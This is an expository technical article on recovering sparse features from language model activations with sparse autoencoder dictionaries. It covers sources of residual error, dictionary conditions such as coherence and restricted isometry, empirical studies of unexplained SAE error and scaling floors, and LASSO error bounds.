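# Recovering sparse features from model activations that are only approximately sparse

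## The decoding problem and the part no sparse code explains

Sparse decoding means writing a neural network's internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a known list. Each direction corresponds to a feature, a property of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". When the decoding is right, a researcher can see from the chosen directions which features were active. Real internal states never equal such a sum exactly, and the remainder can change which directions a decoder picks.

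### Activations, feature directions and dictionaries

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, called the activation, x, with d entries, often a few thousand. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an image network, where adding the activations for an elephant and a pink ball gave a vector close to the activation for a picture containing both.

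Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active and strengths cannot be negative, a simple nonlinear readout recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when nothing is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

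Sparsity makes the problem solvable, provided the decoder uses it. If only a small number k of features are active on any one input, far fewer combinations of features can produce the same activation. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compared the dimensions needed to store a million features of which 100 are active at once. With the unknown constants set to 1, their formulas give about 920 dimensions for a decoder that searches for a sparse solution and about 20,000 for a purely linear readout. A typical activation of 4,096 dimensions lies between the two.

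The list of directions usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a sparse vector of coefficients in one pass, by multiplying it by a matrix and then applying a rule that sets most entries to zero. The common TopK rule keeps the k largest entries. The decoder multiplies the coefficients by a matrix D and adds a constant offset. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together until the output resembles the input. After training, the m columns of D, called atoms, serve as the dictionary. Each atom has length 1, and m is much larger than d. In what follows, x is the activation minus the constant offset.

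Now a fresh activation arrives, and D stays as it is. The decoding problem, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) write it in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, is

minimise ‖x − Dz‖₂ over all z with ‖z‖₀ ≤ k.

Here z is the code, with one coefficient per atom. ‖·‖₂ is ordinary length, and ‖z‖₀ counts the nonzero coefficients, whose positions form the support S. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard in general, and a direct search has to try every set of k atoms, so practical decoders approximate the solution. The LASSO replaces the count of nonzero coefficients with a penalty on their absolute sum, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) adds atoms one at a time, and the SAE's own encoder computes the code in a single pass. Most SAEs require nonnegative coefficients, while the classical theory allows both signs.

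Any of these decoders can run on any dictionary, so one can study the two separately. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) does this in its theoretical analysis, pairing a trained SAE's dictionary with OMP so that the analysis does not depend on the quirks of the encoder. But decoding is only correct relative to the dictionary D, and a good decoder cannot repair a bad dictionary. In synthetic experiments with known features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that SAE atoms often pointed in substantially wrong directions, and that a better decoder on the same atoms did not meaningfully improve recovery.

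### The residual error and its four sources

Write the activation as

x = Dz + e,

where z is the intended sparse code and e, the residual error, is everything that code does not explain. Tropp (2004), in *Just Relax*, studied the same model for signals in general, with e as additive noise. In a signal received over a wire, e might really be noise. A network computes its activations deterministically, so most of e has to come from somewhere more specific, and four sources matter.

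Weak features come first. Suppose z lists the strength of every dictionary feature in the activation, and z_k keeps only the k largest entries. The rest is the tail, and its usual measure is the tail error

σ_k(z)₁ = ‖z − z_k‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. A small tail error rules out a code whose weight is spread over many weak features. The sum can be large even when no single term is: a hundred features at strength 0.01 give a tail error of 1, as much as one strong feature, although their combined vector has length only 0.1 if their atoms are perpendicular. Taking z_k as the intended code moves D(z − z_k) into e. One can also leave the tail in z and account for it separately, as Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) do in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, where it enters the error bound as σ_k(z)₁/√k.

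Some features have no atom, in part because a dictionary of limited size leaves out rare ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which a trained dictionary is stable, meaning that small changes to it or to its codes bring no improvement. A feature that varies widely while the existing atoms are inactive can also stay in the residual without violating those conditions, so further training may not add an atom for it.

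A third contribution is the dense component, a part of the activation that is present on most inputs and lies in a few directions. An atom devoted to it would be active on nearly every input, so it is not sparse in the relevant sense, though it may be simple to describe. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dense" more broadly, for whatever in an activation is not a sparse sum of linear features.

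What remains after all this is noise. In a network the word covers structure that nobody has modelled, such as nonlinear features, as well as small effects with no pattern worth naming. Putting the pieces together, with z_k as the intended code,

e = D(z − z_k) + (missing atoms) + (dense component) + (noise).

Nobody observes e directly. A researcher sees the fitted residual r = x − Dẑ, where ẑ is the code that the decoder returned. Substituting the model gives

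r = e + D(z − ẑ),

so r mixes the residual error with the decoder's own mistakes. Engels and colleagues make the same distinction when they split SAE error into a dense part, absent features and an error that the SAE itself introduces. A decoder can even make r shorter than e, by using the wrong atoms to absorb part of e.

In trained models, r does not vanish as k grows. For the Gemma 3 1B language model and a dictionary of 8,192 atoms, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals of 0.28 at k = 32, 0.23 at k = 64 and 0.20 at k = 128. Quadrupling the number of active atoms reduced the residual by a little over a quarter. The paper cites these residuals to support assuming sparsity. They do support approximate sparsity, but they give little evidence of whether the chosen atoms were the right ones.

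### Three aims, and why the support matters most

An example small enough to check by hand makes that last point concrete. Take three atoms from a larger dictionary:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0.4, 0.4, 0.825)

All have length 1, up to rounding. Suppose the other atoms point into dimensions that the example leaves out, so that only d₃ can compete with the true features. The true code is (1, 0.5, 0): feature 1 is strong, feature 2 is half as strong and feature 3 is absent. The residual error is (0, 0, t) with t ≥ 0, so the decoder receives

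x = (1, 0.5, t).

The arithmetic is the same whether t is the strength of a missing atom that points along the third axis or the size of a dense component there.

Decoding can have any of three goals. The first is a small reconstruction error, ‖x − Dẑ‖₂, which researchers often report for a whole dataset as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. The second is a small coefficient error, ‖ẑ − z‖₂, which requires strengths close to the true ones. The third is the correct support, whatever the exact strengths. A code can easily meet one of these goals and miss another. With t = 0.33, four possible codes compare as follows.

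| Code | Reconstruction error | Coefficient error | Atoms selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0), the true code | 0.33 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| (0.78, 0, 0.56) | 0.31 | 0.78 | 1, 3 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.01) | 0.32 | 0.01 | 1, 2, 3 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 1, 2 |

The code (0.78, 0, 0.56) omits a real feature and includes an absent one, yet it reconstructs the activation better than the true code does. It is the best fit that any two of these atoms can achieve, so a perfect solver for the decoding problem with k = 2 would return it. The code (1, 0.5, 0.01) has almost exactly the right strengths but includes a feature that is absent. The code (0.6, 0.1, 0) has poor strengths and a poor reconstruction, but its nonzero entries correspond to the right features.

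For interpretability, the support usually matters most. Researchers attach a description to each atom, then use the active atoms to infer what the network represented, or amplify one to steer the network's behaviour. If a strength is off by a tenth, the interpretation is still mostly right. But a false atom adds an untrue claim to it, and a missed atom leaves out something the network represented. Tropp stressed the importance of the support for signals in general, because the nonzero positions determine which atoms took part.

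Low reconstruction error and a stable dictionary are not enough to show that an encoder has found the right support, even when the error is measured over a whole distribution of activations. Nelson and colleagues prove that there are dictionaries for which, given any continuous k-sparse encoder that uses every atom, another encoder reconstructs equally accurately but selects different supports on a non-negligible share of inputs. The theorem does not show that every trained SAE has such a dictionary.

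Reconstruction is the right target for some purposes, such as replacing x with Dẑ inside the network while keeping its behaviour unchanged. The support is then secondary. Shi and colleagues treat three claims as separate: that this substitution works, that a feature's value can be read off, and that the network uses the feature. Even a correct support does not show that the network uses a feature, because a feature can be present in an activation and play no part in what the network does next.

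### Quantities that describe a dictionary

Whether a decoder finds the right support depends on the residual error and on how much the atoms resemble one another. The theory uses several measures of resemblance. The simplest is coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms:

μ = max |dᵢ · dⱼ| over i ≠ j.

Low coherence rules out both near-duplicate and near-opposite atoms, because coherence uses the absolute value of the inner product. In the example, d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and each has inner product 0.4 with d₃, so μ = 0.4. Coherence is easy to compute, but the pair with the largest absolute inner product determines its value, even if those two atoms are never active together. Tropp regarded it as a quick way to check the hypotheses of his theorems, not as fundamental to the problem.

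The exact recovery coefficient looks at one support at a time. Let D_S be the matrix of the atoms in S, and let D_S† be its pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares coefficients for approximating any vector with those atoms. Then

θ(S) = max over j outside S of ‖D_S† dⱼ‖₁.

In words, one imitates each outside atom as well as possible with the atoms in S, adds up the absolute coefficients and takes the worst case. A value below 1 rules out an outside atom that matches some mixture of the true atoms as well as every true atom does. The reason is a short calculation. For any vector v that is a combination of atoms in S,

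|dⱼ · v| = |(D_S† dⱼ) · (D_Sᵀ v)| ≤ θ(S) · max over i in S of |dᵢ · v|.

When θ(S) < 1, the atom that correlates best with v always belongs to S. In the example, S = {1, 2} and the best approximation of d₃ using d₁ and d₂ is 0.4d₁ + 0.4d₂, which gives θ(S) = 0.8. Any mixture of d₁ and d₂ therefore correlates with d₃ at most 0.8 times as strongly as it does with the better matched of d₁ and d₂.

The threshold of 1 is sharp in the worst case over the atoms' strengths. *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* (2011) notes that if θ(S) reaches 1, some combination of the atoms in S leads OMP to a wrong atom at its first step, even with no residual error. A particular activation may still decode correctly.

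If the coherence μ is below 1/(2k − 1), then θ(S) < 1 for every support S of size k. This test is conservative. For k = 2 it requires μ < 1/3, so the example fails with μ = 0.4 even though θ(S) = 0.8 meets the condition. But θ(S) is harder to use across a whole dictionary because it requires checking every support of size k, which *When does OMP achieve exact recovery with continuous dictionaries?* (2019) describes as of limited practical interest.

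The restricted isometry constant δ_s concerns lengths. It is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_s)‖v‖₂² ≤ ‖Dv‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖v‖₂²

holds for every v with at most s nonzero entries. If δ_s is small, every set of s atoms behaves almost like a set of perpendicular directions. A value of δ_2k below 1 rules out two different k-sparse codes that produce the same activation: their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so D cannot send it to zero. For the three atoms of the example, ‖Dv‖₂² stays between about 0.43 and 1.57 times ‖v‖₂². No two codes on these atoms collide, and yet the wrong pair of atoms won at t = 0.33. Unique codes in the absence of error do not guarantee the right support once there is some.

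The restricted eigenvalue, which goes back to *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* (2008), weakens this requirement. It considers only vectors v that put a good share of their weight on the true support, in the sense that their absolute sum outside S is at most L times their absolute sum on S. The constant L is 1 in the error-free case and larger otherwise. Over those vectors one takes

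φ²(S) = min ‖Dv‖₂² / ‖v_S‖₂²,

where v_S is the part of v on S. A positive value rules out a mistake in the true features' strengths that other atoms could cancel completely, leaving no trace in the activation. In the example φ²(S) is about 0.68. The minimum occurs when one raises the strengths of d₁ and d₂ equally and uses a negative amount of d₃ to offset part of the change.

*On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso* (van de Geer and Bühlmann, 2009) compares these conditions, which serve different aims. A restricted eigenvalue condition is enough for the LASSO to have small reconstruction and coefficient errors, and it covers a fairly general class of dictionaries. Van de Geer and Bühlmann describe the irrepresentable condition, θ(S) < 1 in its standard form, as sufficient and essentially necessary for the LASSO to recover the correct support. So the LASSO can estimate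 feature strengths accurately with a dictionary that doesn't let it reliably identify which features are active.

None of these quantities involves the residual error e, whose direction matters as much as its size. The natural measure is the spurious correlation ‖Dᵀe‖∞, the largest absolute inner product between e and any atom. A small residual that lines up with an absent atom can look like a feature, even though a larger one nearly orthogonal to every atom would do little harm to the selection. In the example, e has inner product 0 with d₁ and d₂ and 0.825t with d₃, the one atom that should stay inactive. We can therefore compare decoders by the largest t at which each still selects d₁ and d₂ and leaves out d₃.

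## Finding out what the unexplained part consists of

A decoder that leaves a fifth of an activation's energy unexplained may have chosen nearly all the right features or chosen badly. How well it chooses depends less on the size of the residual error e than on the error's spurious correlation with the features, ‖Dᵀe‖∞, which can differ more than tenfold between errors of equal size.

### Size and direction of the error

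Activations in the Gemma 2 2B language model have d = 2,304 dimensions. Suppose a dictionary for them has m = 16,384 atoms, that k = 60 features are active, each with strength a, and that their atoms are nearly perpendicular. The sparse code then has energy (squared length) 60a². If that is 80% of the total, the total is 75a² and the error e has energy 15a². Its length is √15 · a, or about 3.9a, almost four times the strength of any single feature.

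Now let e point in a random direction, unrelated to the dictionary. Its inner product with any one atom is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.9a/√2304, or 0.08a. The largest of m such values is about √(2 ln m) = 4.4 standard deviations from zero, which gives

‖Dᵀe‖∞ ≈ 3.9a · √(2 ln m / d) ≈ 0.36a.

That is well below a, the amount an active feature contributes to its own atom's score. If an error of the same length lies along one inactive atom, the spurious correlation is 3.9a, and the atom looks like the strongest feature in the activation. Other errors of this length fall between these two cases.

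| What the error consists of | Largest correlation with an atom outside the intended support |
|---|---|
| A random direction | 0.36a |
| 1,500 weak dictionary features, each of strength 0.1a | about 0.4a |
| 15 missing features of strength a, one of them at cosine 0.7 to an atom | about 0.7a |
| One inactive atom | 3.9a |

All four rows have the same fraction of variance unexplained. The figures assume that the atoms otherwise behave like random directions, which is optimistic because training places atoms where activations vary most, and errors tend to vary there too.

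### Four tests on the fitted residual

The observable fitted residual r is usually smaller than e. If the decoder found the right support S and then refitted the strengths by least squares, r = (I − P_S)e, where P_S is the projection onto the span of the atoms in S. The coefficients absorb the part of e inside that span. For a random error, this removes only k/d of e's energy, about 2.6%.

The loss is much greater when e resembles an atom, because decoders favour atoms that correlate with the activation. In the last row of the table, a decoder that keeps 60 atoms selects the false atom with strength 3.9a and drops a true one. Only the dropped feature remains in r, so the unexplained energy falls from 20% to about 1.3%. The most harmful error in the table therefore leaves the smallest residual, and a large r with some pattern in it can be more informative than a small one.

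Four measurements help to find such a pattern. The simplest is the length of r on each token. Unlike an average over the dataset, it shows whether the error is moderate everywhere or concentrated on a few kinds of text.

The next quantity to compute is the largest correlation between r and an unselected atom, divided by the length of r. At the sizes above, this ratio is about 0.09 for a random direction and 1 for a residual that lies along an atom. Selected atoms are left out because, after a least-squares refit, r is perpendicular to them and the correlation is always zero. Random vectors with the same covariance as the residuals would give a stricter baseline than 0.09.

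The covariance of r over many tokens shows whether the error favours certain directions. Its eigenvalues give the variance along each principal direction. In the example, the average is 15a²/2304, or about 0.0065a² per direction. A dense component holding half the error's variance in ten directions would give each of them 0.75a², more than a hundred times the average, and can therefore show up clearly in the spectrum. A missing feature of strength a that is active on one token in a thousand adds only about 0.001a², which is hard to detect there.

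Finally, one can fit a linear map that predicts the error r from the activation x on some tokens, then measure on other tokens the share of variance in r that it explains (R²). The map predicts r well when the error lies in directions where the explained part of the activation varies little. It mostly fails to predict errors that come from the decoder's choice of atoms, because that choice is not a linear function of x.

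The definitions suggest the following patterns, which real residuals mix.

| Source of the error | Length across tokens | Correlation with unselected atoms | Covariance spectrum | Linear prediction from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak features | Falls steadily as k grows | Slightly raised for many atoms | Broad | Partial |
| Missing atoms | Peaks on particular kinds of text | Raised for the nearest atoms | No clear peak if the features are rare | Good if their directions are separate from those of explained features |
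| Dense component | Substantial on most tokens | Same few atoms on most tokens | A few large eigenvalues | Good under the same condition |
| Unstructured noise | Nearly constant | Close to the random baseline | Flat | Usually poor |
| Decoder mistakes | Falls when a better solver replaces the decoder | One atom may stand out | Broad | Poor |

### How predictable SAE errors are

Engels and colleagues applied linear prediction to 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections trained on the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The data were 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, so the researchers dropped the first 200 of each passage, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted the linear maps on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

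A linear function of the activation x accounted for 70–95% of the token-to-token variance in the squared length of the unexplained part, r. One would expect this if r consisted largely of missing features with nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose that each such feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength s. When present, it adds s² to the squared length of r, and the inner product of x with s times the feature's direction is also about s². Adding up these scaled directions gives one vector whose inner product with x predicts the squared length. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token, the length of the activation or the language model's loss, did clearly worse except in the first few layers. The tokens that were hard to reconstruct were also largely the same for small and large SAEs.

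Predicting the whole vector r was harder. R² ranged from 15% to 72%, and it fell as the dictionary grew or as more atoms became active. These values are averages over coordinates, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, they may differ from the share of the error's total variance that the map explains. Shrinkage alone does not account for the linear map's predictions. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the map only corrected for that, its predictions would be parallel to x, and their cosine with x was only about 0.5.

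The linear map B splits the residual in two (leaving out a constant offset):

r = Bx + (r − Bx).

Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance when the number of active atoms was fixed. Larger dictionaries miss fewer features, so they inferred that the missing features are mainly in the linear error. They argued that the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error.

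The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear error. The researchers also took one SAE with about 16,000 atoms, whose two error parts were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the one trained on the linear part. Its atoms were also about five percentage points less interpretable, by a test in which a language model describes an atom and then uses the description to predict where the atom is active. The nonlinear error still affected the model's predictions, as adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost prediction accuracy roughly in proportion to that part's size.

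They also replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy solver related to OMP, keeping the trained dictionaries and the number of active atoms per token the same. This reduced total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

### Can the nonlinear part contain missing features?

Linear prediction can fail even when the error consists entirely of linear features. Let x = s + e, where s is the explained part and e is a sum of missing features uncorrelated with s. Suppose that e has a share f of the activation's variance and that both parts vary equally in all directions. The best linear prediction of e from x is then f · x. Its R² is only f, and the variance it leaves unexplained, as a share of the activation's variance, is

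f(1 − f).

With f = 0.2, the test would attribute 16% of the activation's variance to nonlinear error, even though the activation contains only linear features. This happens because missing features overlap with explained ones in superposition, and a linear map cannot separate two features that share a direction.

A simulation by Engels and colleagues shows the same failure. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once, then hid some of the features without adding noise. A reliable test would have found no nonlinear error. Instead, the variance explained by the visible features and the linear prediction together followed a parabola, lowest when they hid an intermediate number of features. The formula above, 1 − f(1 − f), predicts such a curve.

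The test worked better on more realistic data. The researchers used an SAE's reconstructions as activations, hid some of its atoms and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activation, and their estimate of the SAE's own error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to its output. The features in these artificial activations overlap realistically, but they are all features that the SAE had learned. Features that it failed to learn may overlap more with the rest.

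The share of nonlinear error is also less constant across layers than the main result suggests. At the four other layers examined, two in each Gemma model, it decreased somewhat as dictionaries grew, although fewer SAEs were available for those layers.

The SAEs trained on the two error parts are also inconclusive. A sparse dictionary explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part (an FVU of 0.59) and 46% in the linear part. Some of that 41% may come from features the original SAE already had. In the calculation above, the nonlinear error is e − f · x = (1 − f)e − f · s, so subtracting the prediction adds a reversed, weakened copy of the explained features. Consistent with this, a linear function of the SAE's reconstruction predicted half the variance of the nonlinear error.

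Gradient pursuit is a narrower test because it can change which atoms the decoder uses and how strongly, but not the atoms themselves. Its small effect is evidence against poor encoding as the main source of nonlinear error. Badly placed atoms or missing features could still be responsible.

Still, real SAE errors differ from the extreme case in the calculation. Their R² reached 72%, far above f, the missing share of variance. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active atoms, the fitted curve for total FVU is 0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317), which gives 0.31 at 16,384 atoms and 0.22 at about a million. Over that range f(1 − f) falls by a fifth, but the measured nonlinear error hardly changed. The measurements therefore support the weaker conclusion that the nonlinear part contains a smaller proportion of missing features than the linear part, but they do not show that it contains none.

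Training SAEs on a narrower domain gives direct evidence that some of the error consists of missing features. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models, using only medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). With the same number of active atoms, these SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same capacity, which were trained on at least 4 billion tokens of general text. Their remaining error was also smaller and less linearly predictable.

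The new atoms help explain the gain. They included atoms for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the ear, whereas the examples from a Gemma Scope SAE included atoms for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". The language model already represented the medical concepts in a form that a sparse dictionary could learn, so a general dictionary would have left part of them in its residual. Some of the improvement may not come from new features, because a dictionary trained on uniformly formatted text can also fit that format better, and one dominant direction can inflate the variance explained. Still, when a general dictionary leaves part of the activations on specialised text unexplained, missing atoms are an obvious possible cause.

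### Why wider dictionaries stop helping

If missing features were the whole problem, a large enough dictionary would remove the error. Early scaling experiments suggested otherwise. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million atoms on OpenAI's GPT-4. Their normalised reconstruction error followed a power law in the number of atoms plus a constant that depends only on k:

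floor(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

At k = 60 the floor is about 0.19. The part of the error that still shrinks with width is about 0.08 at 16 million atoms, so the floor makes up about 70% of the remaining error. Activating more atoms hardly lowers the floor, which falls from 0.20 at k = 32 to 0.18 at k = 128.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor and did not know its cause. They suggested that activations might contain some unstructured noise. To test this, they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise with as many dimensions as the activations of GPT-2 small. Error on the noise fell with dictionary size with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 on the real activations. Each doubling of the dictionary removed about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on activations. The experiment shows that noise would flatten the curve, but it does not show that GPT-4's activations contain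 noise.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the floor to curvature. It treats the activations at a layer as points on a curved surface inside the larger space. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on it. Near any point, a few atoms can span the flat plane that touches the surface there, but the surface bends away from that plane. The gap grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the point.

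The researchers analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, too few to fit a floor, so they first fitted a power law without one to every layer. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together predicted the power law's exponent on blocks of layers left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger. No function of depth alone reached an R² above 0.18.

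The floor probably explains much of that result, because it makes a plain power law look shallower. At three layers of Gemma 2 2B where more widths were available, the plain exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose. Once the fit included a floor, all three exponents lay between 0.38 and 0.40. The floors could be estimated at only three layers in each of the two models. Within each model, they were higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension were higher, which is suggestive but limited evidence given so few layers.

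Zaher and colleagues separated the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature using 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions. They trained SAEs on each surface, with 32 active atoms and up to 4,096 atoms in total. Among surfaces of at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. For the error left at the largest width, curvature explained 51% and intrinsic dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed exactly flat surfaces almost perfectly.

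This is good evidence that curvature slows progress at practical widths. But as Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide dictionary can place atoms in every direction and reconstruct any activation with just one of them. So *The Geometric Wall* cannot be right for every dictionary when it argues, in an appendix, that for small k a curved surface leaves some error however many atoms there are. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that curvature alone does not establish a permanent floor, and that a fitted constant is an extrapolation beyond the widths anyone has measured. The practical obstacle is the number of atoms required, since halving their spacing on a 20-dimensional surface takes about 2²⁰, or a million, times as many.

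Undertraining may also contribute. Gemma Scope's million-atom SAEs were trained on 16 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of what the GPT-4 experiments suggest they needed to converge. If the largest SAEs are undertrained, the error curve flattens too early and the fitted floor is too high.

For a decoder, an error due to curvature is worse than noise of the same size, because it points towards other atoms. If a feature's values lie on a circle with an atom every 30 degrees, and an activation falls halfway between two atoms, fitting one of them leaves a residual about 0.26 times as long as the activation. The residual's cosine similarity with the neighbouring atom is 0.5, compared with 0.09 for a random direction at the sizes used earlier. The decoder will readily add the neighbour, so the support will contain two atoms for a single feature.

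## Decoding with the LASSO: error bounds and correct selection

A decoder that only minimises reconstruction error will readily add an absent atom that resembles the residual error. The LASSO counters this by putting a price on coefficients. It returns the code ẑ that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the penalty λ > 0 sets the price. Raising λ generally removes atoms, and once λ reaches ‖Dᵀx‖∞ the code is zero. The problem is convex, so standard algorithms can solve it without searching through sets of atoms.

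Accurate strengths and a correct support require different conditions on the dictionary, and they can also require different values of λ.

### Bounding the error in the strengths

Suppose that z has exactly k nonzero entries, on the support S, and write h = ẑ − z. Since ẑ minimises the objective, the objective is no higher at ẑ than at the true code z. Substituting x = Dz + e and cancelling ½‖e‖₂² gives

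½‖Dh‖₂² ≤ (Dᵀe)·h + λ(‖z‖₁ − ‖ẑ‖₁).

The first term on the right is at most ‖Dᵀe‖∞‖h‖₁, so if λ ≥ 2‖Dᵀe‖∞, it is at most ½λ‖h‖₁. For the second term, split h into h_S, its part on the true support, and h_out, the rest. The true code has no weight outside S, so h_out adds its full absolute sum to ‖ẑ‖₁, while h_S can lower ‖ẑ‖₁ by at most ‖h_S‖₁. The second term is therefore at most λ(‖h_S‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁). Adding the two limits and doubling gives

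‖Dh‖₂² + λ‖h_out‖₁ ≤ 3λ‖h_S‖₁.

It follows that h lies in a cone, the set of vectors with

‖h_out‖₁ ≤ 3‖h_S‖₁.

In other words, the total strength of the false atoms is at most three times the total error on the true ones.

The same inequality limits ‖Dh‖₂² to 3λ‖h_S‖₁, which is at most 3λ√k‖h‖₂ because h_S has only k entries. To get from Dh to h, let κ be the largest number for which ‖Dv‖₂² ≥ κ‖v‖₂² for every v in the cone. This is a stricter relative of the restricted eigenvalue φ²(S) with L = 3, since it uses the whole length of v and not just the part on S. If κ > 0, dividing by κ‖h‖₂ gives

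‖ẑ − z‖₂ ≤ 3λ√k / κ.

*Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* proves bounds of this kind for Gaussian noise. The bound grows in proportion to λ and to the square root of the number of active features, and it also grows as κ shrinks. Here λ has to be at least twice the spurious correlation.

In the running example, x = (1, 0.5, t) and only features 1 and 2 are active. With t = 0.05, twice the spurious correlation is 0.08, so λ = 0.1 is large enough. For the three atoms, κ is about 0.43, which gives a bound of 0.98 on the coefficient error. The LASSO returns about (0.89, 0.39, 0.03), an error of 0.16.

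### Codes that are only approximately sparse

Now let z have a tail, and let S contain its k largest entries. The tail can shrink too, which allows ‖ẑ‖₁ to fall further below ‖z‖₁. The same steps then give

‖h_out‖₁ ≤ 3‖h_S‖₁ + 4σ_k(z)₁.

This set is no longer a cone, because it contains every sufficiently short vector, whatever its direction. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions has some directions v with Dv = 0, so no positive κ can work for the whole set. One has to allow a tolerance τ², and require only that ‖Dv‖₂² ≥ κ‖v‖₂² − τ². The result is

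‖ẑ − z‖₂² ≤ 9λ²k/κ² + 8λσ_k(z)₁/κ + 2τ²/κ.

*A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (2010) proves a general version of the bound that covers many other penalties. The first term is the error from estimating k strengths, the second is from the tail, and the third is from directions that cannot be determined from the activation.

The decoder never uses k, so the bound holds for every k for which suitable κ and τ exist. Counting more entries as main features raises the first term and lowers the second. A sensible dividing line is η = λ/κ. Suppose the strengths decay fast enough that Σ|zⱼ|^q ≤ R for some q between 0 and 1. Then at most Rη^(−q) entries exceed η, and the others add up to at most Rη^(1−q). Together the first two terms are at most

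17Rη^(2−q).

Halving λ cuts this bound on the squared error to about a quarter when q is close to 0, where the code is nearly sparse, but only to a half when q = 1. A proof cited in the 2010 framework paper shows that, for random dictionaries and noise, no algorithm achieves a faster rate over all codes of this type.

Counting a tail as part of e can give a tighter bound. Suppose a code has two strong features and a hundred features of strength 0.01, all with mutually perpendicular atoms. The tail error is 1, so with λ = 0.1 and κ = 1 the first two terms allow a coefficient error of 0.99. If the weak features are counted as part of e instead, they contribute a correlation of only 0.01 with any atom. The simpler bound then limits the distance from the two-feature code to 0.42, and adding the tail's length of 0.1 limits the distance from the full code to about 0.52.

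### Bounds that use only the size of the error

A related decoder is basis pursuit, which finds the code with the smallest absolute sum that reproduces x exactly. To allow for error, one relaxes the constraint:

minimise ‖z‖₁ over all z with ‖x − Dz‖₂ ≤ ε.

Each solution also solves the LASSO for some λ, but that λ depends on the activation. If ε is at least ‖e‖₂, the true code satisfies the constraint. Then both ẑ and z reconstruct x to within ε, so ‖Dh‖₂ ≤ 2ε, and ẑ has the smaller absolute sum, so h lies in a narrower cone with constant 1 instead of 3 (plus an allowance for the tail). Setting ε = ‖e‖₂, Candes and colleagues derived

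‖ẑ − z‖₂ ≤ C₀σ_k(z)₁/√k + C₁‖e‖₂.

The proof requires δ_3k + 3δ_4k < 2, where δ_s is the restricted isometry constant. At δ_4k = 1/5, the constants are C₀ ≈ 8.77 and C₁ ≈ 12.04, and for exactly sparse codes C₁ falls to 8.82.

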